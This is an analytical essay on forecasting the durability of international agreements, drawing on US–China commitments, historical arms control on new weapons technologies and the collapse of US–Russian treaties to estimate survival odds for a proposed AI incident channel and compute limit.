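In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline on cybercrime. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% over two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Chinese military reforms, an anti-corruption campaign and American criminal charges against Chinese officers may explain part of the decline.

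The dialogue changed format in 2017 and then lapsed. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken its promise, which China denied. Neither government formally renounced the understanding, so there is no clear date on which it ended.

The Phase One trade deal of January 2020 is much easier to score. China promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021, $200 billion more than at 2017 levels. It bought $288.8 billion, according to The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022). Chad Bown's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) puts this at 57% of the commitment. China met 83% of its commitment on farm goods, Andrew Mullen reported in the South China Morning Post.

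The 57% is misleading as a compliance rate, because most of the total was trade that China would probably have done anyway. Two years of purchases at 2017 levels would have come to $302.4 billion. The share of the promised increase that China delivered was therefore

(288.8 − 302.4) / 200 = −7%

China bought slightly less than it would have by repeating its 2017 purchases. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but Bown also called the targets "completely unrealistic" in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit* (May 2026). The deal did stop the trade war from escalating, although most tariffs on both sides stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022). The purchase period expired at the end of 2021, but neither side terminated the rest of the agreement, and in October 2025 the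 United States opened an investigation into China's compliance.

The US and China have also tried official talks on AI once before. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them at their 2023 meeting in California, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. This precedent deserves weight in a forecast for the 2026 incident channel because the subject and the two governments are the same.

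At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers this in one sentence, which doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it. Trump and Xi apparently reached a broader understanding on military AI in 2026, according to AsiaOne. No public evidence suggests that either government has acted against the nuclear statement, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out if one had.

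| Commitment | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety talks (1998) | Meetings lapsed and resumed | Still operating |
| Defence hotline (2008) | Little used before 2011; call declined in 2023 | No known termination |
| Ban on commercial cyber theft (2015) | Fewer break-ins at first, then American accusations of breach | Faded without a formal end |
| Phase One purchases (2020) | 57% of the total, none of the increase | Purchase period expired |
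| Official AI talks (2023) | One session | Lapsed |
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Nothing outsiders can check | No known end |

### What six commitments can support

Only the first four commitments are more than five years old, and none had formally ended by its fifth anniversary. But only two still had continued participation at that point. The maritime talks and the hotline were working, while the cyber dialogue had lapsed and Phase One's purchase period had expired. Two out of four is a success rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 93%, which is compatible with almost any prior belief about US–China agreements.

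Even this interval assumes a random sample of independent cases. These are famous agreements that people still discuss, partly because some went badly. Adding the US–China science agreement of 1979, which the two governments have renewed many times, most recently in December 2024, would make the record look better. The cases also share causes. China's August 2022 announcement stopped three military channels at once, but it was one decision about Taiwan and should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

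The military record offers a rough way to separate interruptions from endings. Since 1998 the two governments have suspended or sharply cut military contacts at least five times (in 1999, 2001, 2008, 2010 and 2022). If the average interruption lasted a year, which is a guess, contacts were running normally for about 24 of the 29 years, or 83% of the time. With five interruptions in 24 years of normal contact, the chance of going five years without one would be much lower, at e^(−5 × 5/24), or about 35%.

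The proposed question for the incident channel is whether it will be operating on a single day in September 2031, so the 83% is the more relevant figure, though it is probably too high. It is based on contacts that officials had already established and wanted to restore, whereas the AI channel may take years to start operating, as the hotline did, or stop after a meeting or two, as the 2023 AI talks did.

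The six commitments tell us even less about how long a compute limit would last, because none was a binding treaty that limited the military or technological power of both sides. An interruption would also do far more damage to a compute limit. Naval officers can resume safety talks after 15 months with little lost, but developers could use 15 months without a compute cap to train models well above it.

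## What happened to agreements on fast-changing technologies?

An agreement on a fast-changing technology can lose its effect while every party keeps to it. Suppose the compute limit caps training runs at 10^24 operations, and better algorithms let developers achieve three times as much each year with the same compute (an invented rate). After t years, a legal training run would be worth

10^24 × 3^t

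operations at the efficiency of the starting year. After five years that is 243 times the original cap. The treaty would still be in force and both governments would be complying, but developers could legally build far more capable models than the negotiators had intended.

Technical change can undermine an agreement in at least four ways. The item it limits can stop mattering, as compute partly does in this example. A substitute can fall outside the agreement's definition. Monitoring can fall behind when a weapon becomes easier to hide or harder to tell from civilian equipment. And a country that gains a technical lead, or expects to, can lose its reason to accept the limit. A treaty usually stays formally in force when its limits become obsolete or its definitions prove too narrow, so a count of surviving agreements would not show the damage.

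### Balloons and poison gas

In July 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", so they expected further inventions. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to a treaty note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, and by then progress in aviation had made the great powers more cautious about restrictions. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal.

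The renewal was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the ban is still formally in force. It had no effect on the First World War, in which a German airship bombed Liège within weeks of the outbreak. Germany had never accepted the renewed declaration, so the bombing didn't break it. Most of the great powers had agreed to give up air attacks when they could barely carry them out, and refused to do so again once aircraft looked useful.

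The 1899 conference also banned projectiles for spreading asphyxiating gas. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops instead opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany answered protests by pointing out that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that Germany had already fired shells filled with chemical irritants twice, with little effect. The narrow wording was therefore probably more an excuse for the breach than its cause. Both sides were soon firing gas shells openly.

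### How governments repaired the gas ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poisonous gas in war by any means of delivery. It had no inspections, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War, but apart from Japan's attacks in China, they hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to fear of retaliation, along with the knowledge from the previous war that gas would not decide the outcome.

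The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, so it covers new poisons as soon as they are invented. It also lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, and members can update these lists. Their first additions, in November 2019, were Novichok nerve agents, the type that attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before.

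Governments succeeded in adapting the agreement, but they took 26 years to replace the 1899 wording and did so only after it had failed in a war. They also gave up a weapon of limited value, since gas caused less than 1% of the First World War's deaths. A compute limit would probably need a lower cap every year or two and would restrict a technology that both governments consider extremely valuable.

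### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. For every five tons it allowed Britain and the United States each, it allowed Japan three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed by building more of them. Japan alone laid down 12 heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928.

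Negotiators failed to close this gap at Geneva in 1927, but in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The treaties ended mainly because Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than its rivals. It gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. Aircraft carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships during the Pacific war, too late to explain why the treaties collapsed.

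The powers managed to limit warships, but talks on air and land forces failed. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the powers could limit warships without inspections because battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

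### Missiles with several warheads

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years, but it didn't limit warheads. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, in 1970. By 1975 it had put the three-warhead Minuteman III into 550 of its silos, which raised the number of warheads in them from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union soon followed with missiles that eventually carried up to ten warheads each.

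Negotiators had good reason to count launchers, because satellites could photograph silos but couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. A compute cap has the same weakness, since inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure what developers achieve with them.

Technical change also helped make SALT I possible. A similar proposal had failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I's success. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later put more weight on changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets, but by the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and the two were easy to tell apart.

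SALT I succeeded as a limit on launchers but not on warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to cut their long-range warheads until START I in 1991.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They added the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or endanger civilians. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no military had fielded such a weapon, although many could build one.

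The ban on blinding lasers defines the weapon by what it is designed to do, so better lasers don't make the wording obsolete. The ban also allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind people only temporarily and give armies much of the same advantage. This legal substitute removed most of the temptation to cheat, whereas leaving cruisers unlimited weakened the naval limits. But because governments gave up very little, the ban is weak evidence about a compute limit.

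Members of the 1980 convention can add a protocol without reopening the rest, but only by consensus. In 2007, as Tefera and colleagues recount, governments frustrated by vetoes started separate talks on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and voting. The talks produced a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. The two parties to a compute limit could not bypass each other this way, so either could block an update.

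### Three attempts to compare such cases

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. Grouping their verdicts gives this distribution:

| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, fully or for the most part | 25 |
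| Partly successful | 4 |
| Short-lived, or successful until a later collapse | 6 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 61% succeeded. They conclude that success depends mainly on how useful and how horrible a weapon seems, how clear the rule is, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how few states need to agree. Complete bans worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, because wartime pressures weakened those rules. For new technologies, they recommend basing rules on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details, which nobody can predict.

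The 61% is only a rough guide, because the verdicts are judgements without a published scoring rule and one entry can cover several agreements. For example, SALT I and four later nuclear agreements share a single verdict of "successful". All six entries without a formal treaty or other binding rule are at least partly successful. This may be encouraging for the incident channel, but this part of the list is probably biased because historians notice unwritten restraint mostly when it works.

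Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid picking cases selectively by covering every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon carrier in the modern era. They found 24 technologies and split some into periods because the technology changed, which gave 29 cases. For each case, they asked whether outsiders could easily tell military from civilian versions, and whether armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology widely or only for a few tasks.

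| Military and civilian versions | Use | Cases | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few tasks | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | 16 | Agreements in many |
| Hard to tell apart | Few tasks | 6 | Agreements in 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | 5 | Agreement in 1 |

When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, governments need inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is also widely used, inspectors learn a lot about other weapons and industries, so governments have almost no acceptable way to monitor a deal. The only agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

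Satellites are an example of a technology that moved into that row. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. These changes prevented new agreements, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit survived.

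Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of the same conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. One state promises not to arm, and another monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects the attempt. S is what the deal saves the two parties, G is the advantage from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

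With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 22%. If technical progress doubles λ to 0.2, the required chance rises to over 60%. The monitored state can accept only a limited chance of detection, because inspections also reveal other secrets. If that limit were 40%, the change in λ would make the deal impossible, even though neither government had become less trustworthy.

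Coe and Vaynman tested their model on the weapons inspections in Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers' talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only three settings, which the two researchers chose for their variety. The model explains the naval treaties and SALT I well. But the model, like Vaynman and Volpe's data, mainly concerns whether governments reach a deal, and neither gives a rate at which deals end.

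### What this research implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group and consider limits on military AI practically impossible to verify. They suggest regulating behaviour that other governments can observe. But their data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microchips. Much of military AI is of this kind, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory to a type of technology they didn't test.

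Scharre and Lamberth reject a ban on all military AI as unworkable, but are more optimistic about narrow limits. They think governments might control the specialised chips and large computing facilities that AI depends on. Inspectors would then not need to check software, which a government could change as soon as they left. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that more efficient use of compute could give developers with fewer chips the same capabilities.

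*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that AI may advance considerably while diplomats are still negotiating. It also points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm. The compute limit partly avoids this problem because inspectors can physically measure chips and electricity use, but these are only inputs to AI.

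Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but cannot limit their development. If so, the incident channel has much better prospects than the compute limit. The channel doesn't cap anything, so no new algorithm can make it obsolete, and the two governments can apply the term "AI incident" to systems that don't exist yet.

### Is there a usable survival rate?

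Scharre and Lamberth's list contains 13 formal limits on weapons that were new or changing quickly when governments agreed to them. The selection below is rough, and other people would choose slightly differently. Where an entry covers several agreements, the table uses the one named.

| Limit | Weapon already in service | In force after ten years | Scharre and Lamberth's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
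| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Yes | Yes | Obsolete, but followed in spirit |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes | Yes | Successful |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | No | Yes | Failed |
| Explosives from balloons, 1899 | No | No | Short-lived |
| Air attacks on undefended towns, 1907 | No | Yes | Failed |
| Large warships, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Short-lived |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 | Yes | Yes | Failed |
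| Weapons of mass destruction in space, 1967 | No | Yes | Successful |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | No | Yes | Successful |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Successful, then collapsed |
| Missile launchers (SALT I), 1972 | Yes | No | Successful |
| Environmental warfare, 1976 | No | Yes | Successful |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Yes | Successful |

Eleven of the 13 agreements (85%) were formally in force after ten years, but only six (46%) count as successful. The rules on submarines explain much of the difference. They required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it, which would have left the submarine exposed and without its main advantage. The rules never lapsed, but all sides ignored them in the Second World War.

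The 1868 ban on exploding bullets has also lasted but has had little direct effect. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, notes that common modern ammunition, including hand grenades and some heavy machine-gun rounds, appears to break the ban's literal terms. Armies have still mostly avoided bullets meant to explode inside the body, which the ban was mainly intended to prevent.

The 46% success rate is too uncertain to use as a base rate. Even if these were independent, randomly chosen cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 75%. The class also mixes very different problems. Four of the seven limits on weapons not yet in service succeeded (57%), compared with two of the six on weapons that armed forces already had (33%), or one of the six (17%) if SALT I counts as a failure because warheads multiplied. The compute limit resembles this second group, since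 developers have already trained models above the cap.

Few of these agreements had the close monitoring that a compute limit would need. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for all other weapons since 1945. Almost no agreements set verified limits on a fast-changing, widely used technology. This class is more useful for distinguishing the probability that a compute-limit treaty is in force in ten years from the probability that its cap still restricts the most advanced developers. The second probability should be considerably lower, unless the treaty has a procedure for lowering the cap.

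### Was the class chosen with hindsight?

A sceptic can object that people call these technologies fast-changing because they already know which agreements failed. Aircraft now seem an obvious example of rapid change, while few people would think of seabed weapons or blinding lasers, which may have never developed partly because bans on them succeeded. If working agreements slow technologies down, a sample of agreements on technologies that later advanced quickly will over-represent failures. The failure rate in that sample would be high even if rapid change did not make agreements more likely to fail.

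Technology is also easy to blame after an agreement fails. Japan left the naval treaties over its status relative to Britain and the United States, and Germany fired chemical shells before it exploited the gap in the gas ban. According to New Books Network's summary (2026), Vaynman herself now emphasises politics, arguing in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible.

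The best reply is that negotiators often knew in advance that the technology would change. The delegates of 1899 limited the balloon ban to five years and mentioned new methods in its text. The United States was already deploying missiles with multiple warheads when it signed SALT I. A forecaster can also select cases by what people knew at signing, which is why the table includes space weapons, environmental warfare and blinding lasers alongside the famous failures. Vaynman and Volpe go further and code every weapon technology, whether or not an agreement followed.

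This answers only part of the objection. Vaynman and Volpe knew the outcomes when they coded their cases, and none of the three comparisons measures the speed of technical change. A fair test would include every agreement on a technology that met a threshold set beforehand, such as performance per dollar doubling within the five years before signing. Until someone runs that test, the speed of AI progress is a good reason to expect a fixed compute cap to lose its effect, but a much weaker reason to expect either government to withdraw.

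## How much should the collapse of US–Russian arms control count?

When the nuclear treaty New START expired on 5 February 2026, it became the sixth major US–Russian security agreement to end since 2000 without a replacement. These agreements are among the closest precedents for a binding compute limit between rival powers. A forecaster who took their record at face value would give such a limit only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

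A forecast based on the collapse of US–Russian arms control may be too gloomy, depending on what caused the collapse. The agreements may have ended because of an era effect, a change in survival or compliance that affects many agreements in the same period. Or they may have ended because the US–Russian relationship broke down, which would make them weaker evidence about agreements between other countries.

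### The main agreements

The dates below come from the Arms Control Association, which advocates arms control, and the Congressional Research Service. The conventional forces and Open Skies treaties had many members, so the table lists each as ended when the United States or Russia first left.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (missile launchers) | 1972–1977 | Expired; both sides kept to it while they negotiated a successor |
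| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1992–2023 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 |
| START I (long-range weapons) | 1994–2009 | Expired; its successor took effect 14 months later |
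| Open Skies (observation flights) | 2002–2020 | The US withdrew, and Russia followed |
| SORT (deployed warheads) | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
| New START (long-range weapons) | 2011–2026 | Expired with no successor |

The table leaves out SALT II and START II, which never entered into force.

Some of these treaties worked for years before they ended. Members of the CFE treaty had removed more than 50,000 tanks, aircraft and other weapons, and Open Skies had allowed more than 1,500 flights. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia never agreed to resume them. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's caps, and American intelligence found that Russia was still within the caps at the end of that year.

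The caps may even outlast the treaty. In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing them if the United States did the same. New START expired without an American reply, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that six days later Russian officials said they would respect the caps for as long as the United States did. SALT II is a precedent. Both governments pledged to follow it although it never took effect, and the arrangement lasted almost seven years, until President Reagan abandoned it in 1986.

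### Hazards before and after 2000

To calculate the hazards, we can count every ending except SORT's, because a replacement took effect on the day SORT ended. Dividing endings by agreement-years gives these rates:

| Period | Agreement-years | Endings | Yearly hazard | 95% confidence interval | Implied ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 56 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.05% to 9.9% | 83% |
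| 2000–2026 | 97 | 6 | 6.2% | 2.3% to 13.4% | 53% |

The hazard more than tripled after 2000, but the intervals overlap a lot. About 63% of the agreement-years fall after 2000, so most of the endings should fall there even with a constant hazard. In that case, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing at most one of the seven endings before 2000.

The result also depends on where the record is split. Splitting it at 1990, around the end of the Cold War, gives a hazard of 4.2% before and 4.6% after. Splitting it at 2000 produces a contrast largely because the 1990s add many agreement-years and no endings to the earlier period. Choosing 2000 because the endings came later would be fitting the split to the outcome.

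The results also depend on other choices. Dating the end of the CFE treaty and New START from Russia's suspensions raises the post-2000 hazard to 7.6%. Including two treaties limiting underground nuclear tests, both in force since 1990, lowers the hazard to 4.0%. If only withdrawals and expiries with no successor count, there are no endings before 2000 and five afterwards. A constant hazard would produce that pattern about 10% of the time.

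### The agreements that survived

The collapse mostly affected limits on weapons and the monitoring that went with them. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists eight American–Soviet agreements from 1963 to 1989 on communicating in a crisis, avoiding accidents and giving notice of missile launches and exercises. Seven were in force in January 2020. The list gives no status for the eighth, which covers launch notifications. But both governments said in 2023 that they would keep following it, even as they stopped exchanging data under New START.

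By January 2020 these eight agreements had existed for a combined total of about 320 years, and none had ended. That record would be surprising if the yearly hazard were above about 0.9%, so it implies ten-year survival of at least 91%. The two governments have also found new uses for the best known of the agreements, the 1963 hotline. They first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, and in 2016 President Obama used it to warn Putin against interfering in the US election through hacking.

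Regular talks did much worse. The United States and Russia set up a working group on arms control in 2009 and another on cyber security in 2013, and both stopped after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014. A new dialogue on nuclear stability began in 2021 and ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The cyber group, which lasted about a year, is the most similar of these to the AI incident channel because it was meant to keep a misunderstood computer incident from causing a crisis.

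The incident channel's prospects may therefore depend on how the two governments build it. A line with its own equipment and staff on duty would resemble the hotline, while a list of contacts that officials maintain through the AI dialogue would resemble the working groups. Even for a well-built channel, the forecast should be lower than 91%, because the hotline is based on a binding executive agreement and the AI channel isn't.

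### Recent exits elsewhere

Governments have also been leaving agreements unrelated to American–Russian nuclear forces. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. They made up about 3% of its members, and no country had left in the previous 26 years. All five border Russia and said they were leaving because of the threat from it.

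In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented, but note that only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Many of the other bodies on the list are funds, forums or parts of the UN, and a few, including the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up.

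Even so, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals from international organisations have not become more common. This is compatible with a collapse of arms control, partly because their dataset covers organisations, not treaties such as New START. The dataset also stops in 2022, before the landmine exits and the American announcement. Including all six US–Russian endings would add only about one every four years to the three or four withdrawals it records each year. The number of organisations has also grown, so a steady count of withdrawals means each membership has become less likely to end.

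A flat long-run trend can also hide periods with many withdrawals. Withdrawals peaked in 1935–1940, when Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners were leaving international bodies, in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies, and in 1979, after the Iranian revolution. The exits of 2025 and 2026 may be the start of another peak. If so, the long-run average is too optimistic for the next few years. But a ten-year forecast shouldn't assume the peak will last the whole period, because the earlier ones were over within about six years.

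### Correcting for clustering

The confidence intervals above treat each ending as separate evidence, but several were connected. Trump's first administration left the INF and Open Skies treaties within 16 months of each other, citing Russian violations of both. Russia blamed Western support for Ukraine when it suspended New START in February 2023, and it left the CFE treaty that November.

Statisticians can correct for this by asking how many independent cases would carry the same information. If n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the answer is

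n_effective = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of 0 means the cases are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they all move together. With six endings and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7 effective endings. In the next table, the endings and the agreement-years shrink in the same proportion, so the estimated hazard stays at 6.2% while the interval widens.

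| Correlation | Equivalent independent endings | 95% interval for the yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.3% to 13.4% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.3% to 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.6% to 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% to 34% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the post-2000 record is compatible with ten-year survival rates from about 6% to 94%. Because of this clustering, a forecaster should give the record less weight relative to evidence from other classes, though clustering doesn't make the record more encouraging.

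The correlation of 0.5 is a judgement, since six endings are too few to measure it. One check is to group the endings by cause. American plans for missile defence ended the ABM Treaty, START I expired, and hostility between Russia and the West was a major cause of the other four endings. That makes three causes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. Counting the six endings as two or three therefore seems about right.

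The landmine exits are a more extreme case. Five neighbours of Russia responded to the same threat within a few months, so their decisions together count for little more than one piece of evidence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe a slower cluster, in which eight countries left the UN's industrial development agency between 2012 and 2017, after Britain did. The eight may have been following Britain or sharing its complaints, and in either case their exits are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

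The same correction applies to good periods. The INF, CFE and START I treaties all survived the 1990s during the same thaw in relations, so the low hazard before 2000 is also less certain than it looks.

### Correcting for age

Forecasters who think the world has changed can give recent cases more weight without choosing a dividing line such as 2000. A common method is to halve a case's weight after a fixed number of years, called the half-life. If a is the age of the case in years and H is the half-life, then

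weight = 0.5^(a / H)

If the weight of evidence halves every ten years, then in December 2026 the end of New START has a weight of 0.94, and the end of the ABM Treaty, which happened more than 24 years before that date, has a weight of 0.18. The forecaster also needs to apply the weights to the agreement-years, because discounting only the endings would make the estimated hazard too low.

| Half-life | Total weight of the seven endings | Yearly hazard | Implied ten-year survival |
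|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 7.0 | 4.6% | 63% |
| 50 years | 5.8 | 5.2% | 59% |
| 20 years | 4.6 | 6.3% | 52% |
| 10 years | 3.5 | 8.6% | 41% |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 14.4% | 21% |

Changing only the half-life used to discount older evidence can move estimated ten-year survival from 63% to 21%. A shorter half-life sharply raises the estimated rate of endings because four of the seven endings came after mid-2019, when few treaties were left to add years of survival. Future evidence can't lower that rate, because none of the eight agreements still operates between the United States and Russia. As the record ages, the weights of the endings and the agreement-years will shrink in the same proportion, leaving the estimate unchanged.

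A short half-life also makes the clustering problem worse. With a five-year half-life, the four latest endings, which share a cause, carry about 95% of the total weight. The 14.4% is therefore close to an estimate from a single event.

The half-life used to discount old cases should match how quickly the relevant conditions change. Governments turn over every few years, but relations between great powers usually change over decades, so 20 years is a reasonable choice. A 20-year half-life gives almost the same hazard as using only the years since 2000. A forecaster should use only one of these methods, because discounting old cases within the post-2000 record would correct for the same change twice.

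### A new normal or one broken relationship?

Some people think the conditions that sustained arms control have gone for good. Tefera and colleagues call the period since the 1990s the "Great Expiry", because governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. They argue that rivals make such agreements only when they trust each other and both feel highly vulnerable, and that this combination ended with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse.

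These counts show that governments stopped making such agreements, not that existing ones became more fragile. The 1990s may also have been the unusual decade, since the end of the Cold War left a backlog of weapons to remove and made Russia willing to admit inspectors.

The rise of China is a better argument that the collapse reflects a lasting change. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate (RFE/RL, 2026). The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. When Trump announced in 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, he also cited China's missiles, which the treaty didn't cover. The compute limit would face the same risk from countries outside the agreement.

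Diplomacy since New START expired also somewhat supports this view. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. As of December, there were no negotiations on a new treaty.

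The rival view is that these agreements collapsed because one relationship broke down. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) reviews 35 years of American reports on whether Moscow was keeping its commitments. The 1985 report alleged nine Soviet violations. Compliance improved as the Cold War ended and worsened again as relations soured in the 2000s. Ford was a senior State Department official when the paper appeared, and it assesses only Moscow's conduct. But it also finds that Russia consistently complied with the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons while it was violating the INF and CFE treaties, which complicates the paper's argument because it shows that a bad relationship didn't ruin every agreement at once.

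The ABM Treaty fits this view poorly. The United States left it when relations with Russia were fairly good, and Bush and Putin signed SORT three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea, so Russian conduct had little to do with the decision.

Other agreements in the same years suggest that the collapse reflects one broken relationship more than a general weakening of agreements. A general weakening should have raised withdrawals from international organisations by 2022, but they didn't rise, and no member left the Chemical Weapons Convention. The landmine exits came from countries that fear Russia, so they fit the broken relationship too. The American list of 66 bodies to leave doesn't fit that explanation. Together with the ABM, INF and Open Skies withdrawals, it suggests that the United States has become readier to leave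 agreements in general, which would also affect a deal with China.

This is only mildly reassuring for the compute limit, because that treaty would depend on a single relationship too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit has an 80% chance of lasting ten years if US–China relations hold up and a 20% chance if they break down as US–Russian relations did. With a 30% chance of a breakdown, the limit's overall chance is

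0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 62%

Raising the chance of a breakdown to 50% lowers the result to 50%. Someone who accepts the one-relationship view therefore can't discard the Russian cases, and has to estimate how likely a similar breakdown is between the United States and China.

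## Can a dispute over the right reference class be settled?

Two forecasters can agree about why US–Russian arms control collapsed and still disagree about how much that collapse matters for a US–China compute limit. One may treat the limit as another treaty between nuclear rivals, while the other compares it with the export control groups, nearly all of which have lasted. Both have counted real cases, so counting more won't settle the disagreement.

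### The narrowest class with good statistics

The logician John Venn wrote about this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In one of his examples, which uses made-up figures, John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, so the two statistics lead to opposite conclusions about whether Smith should go.

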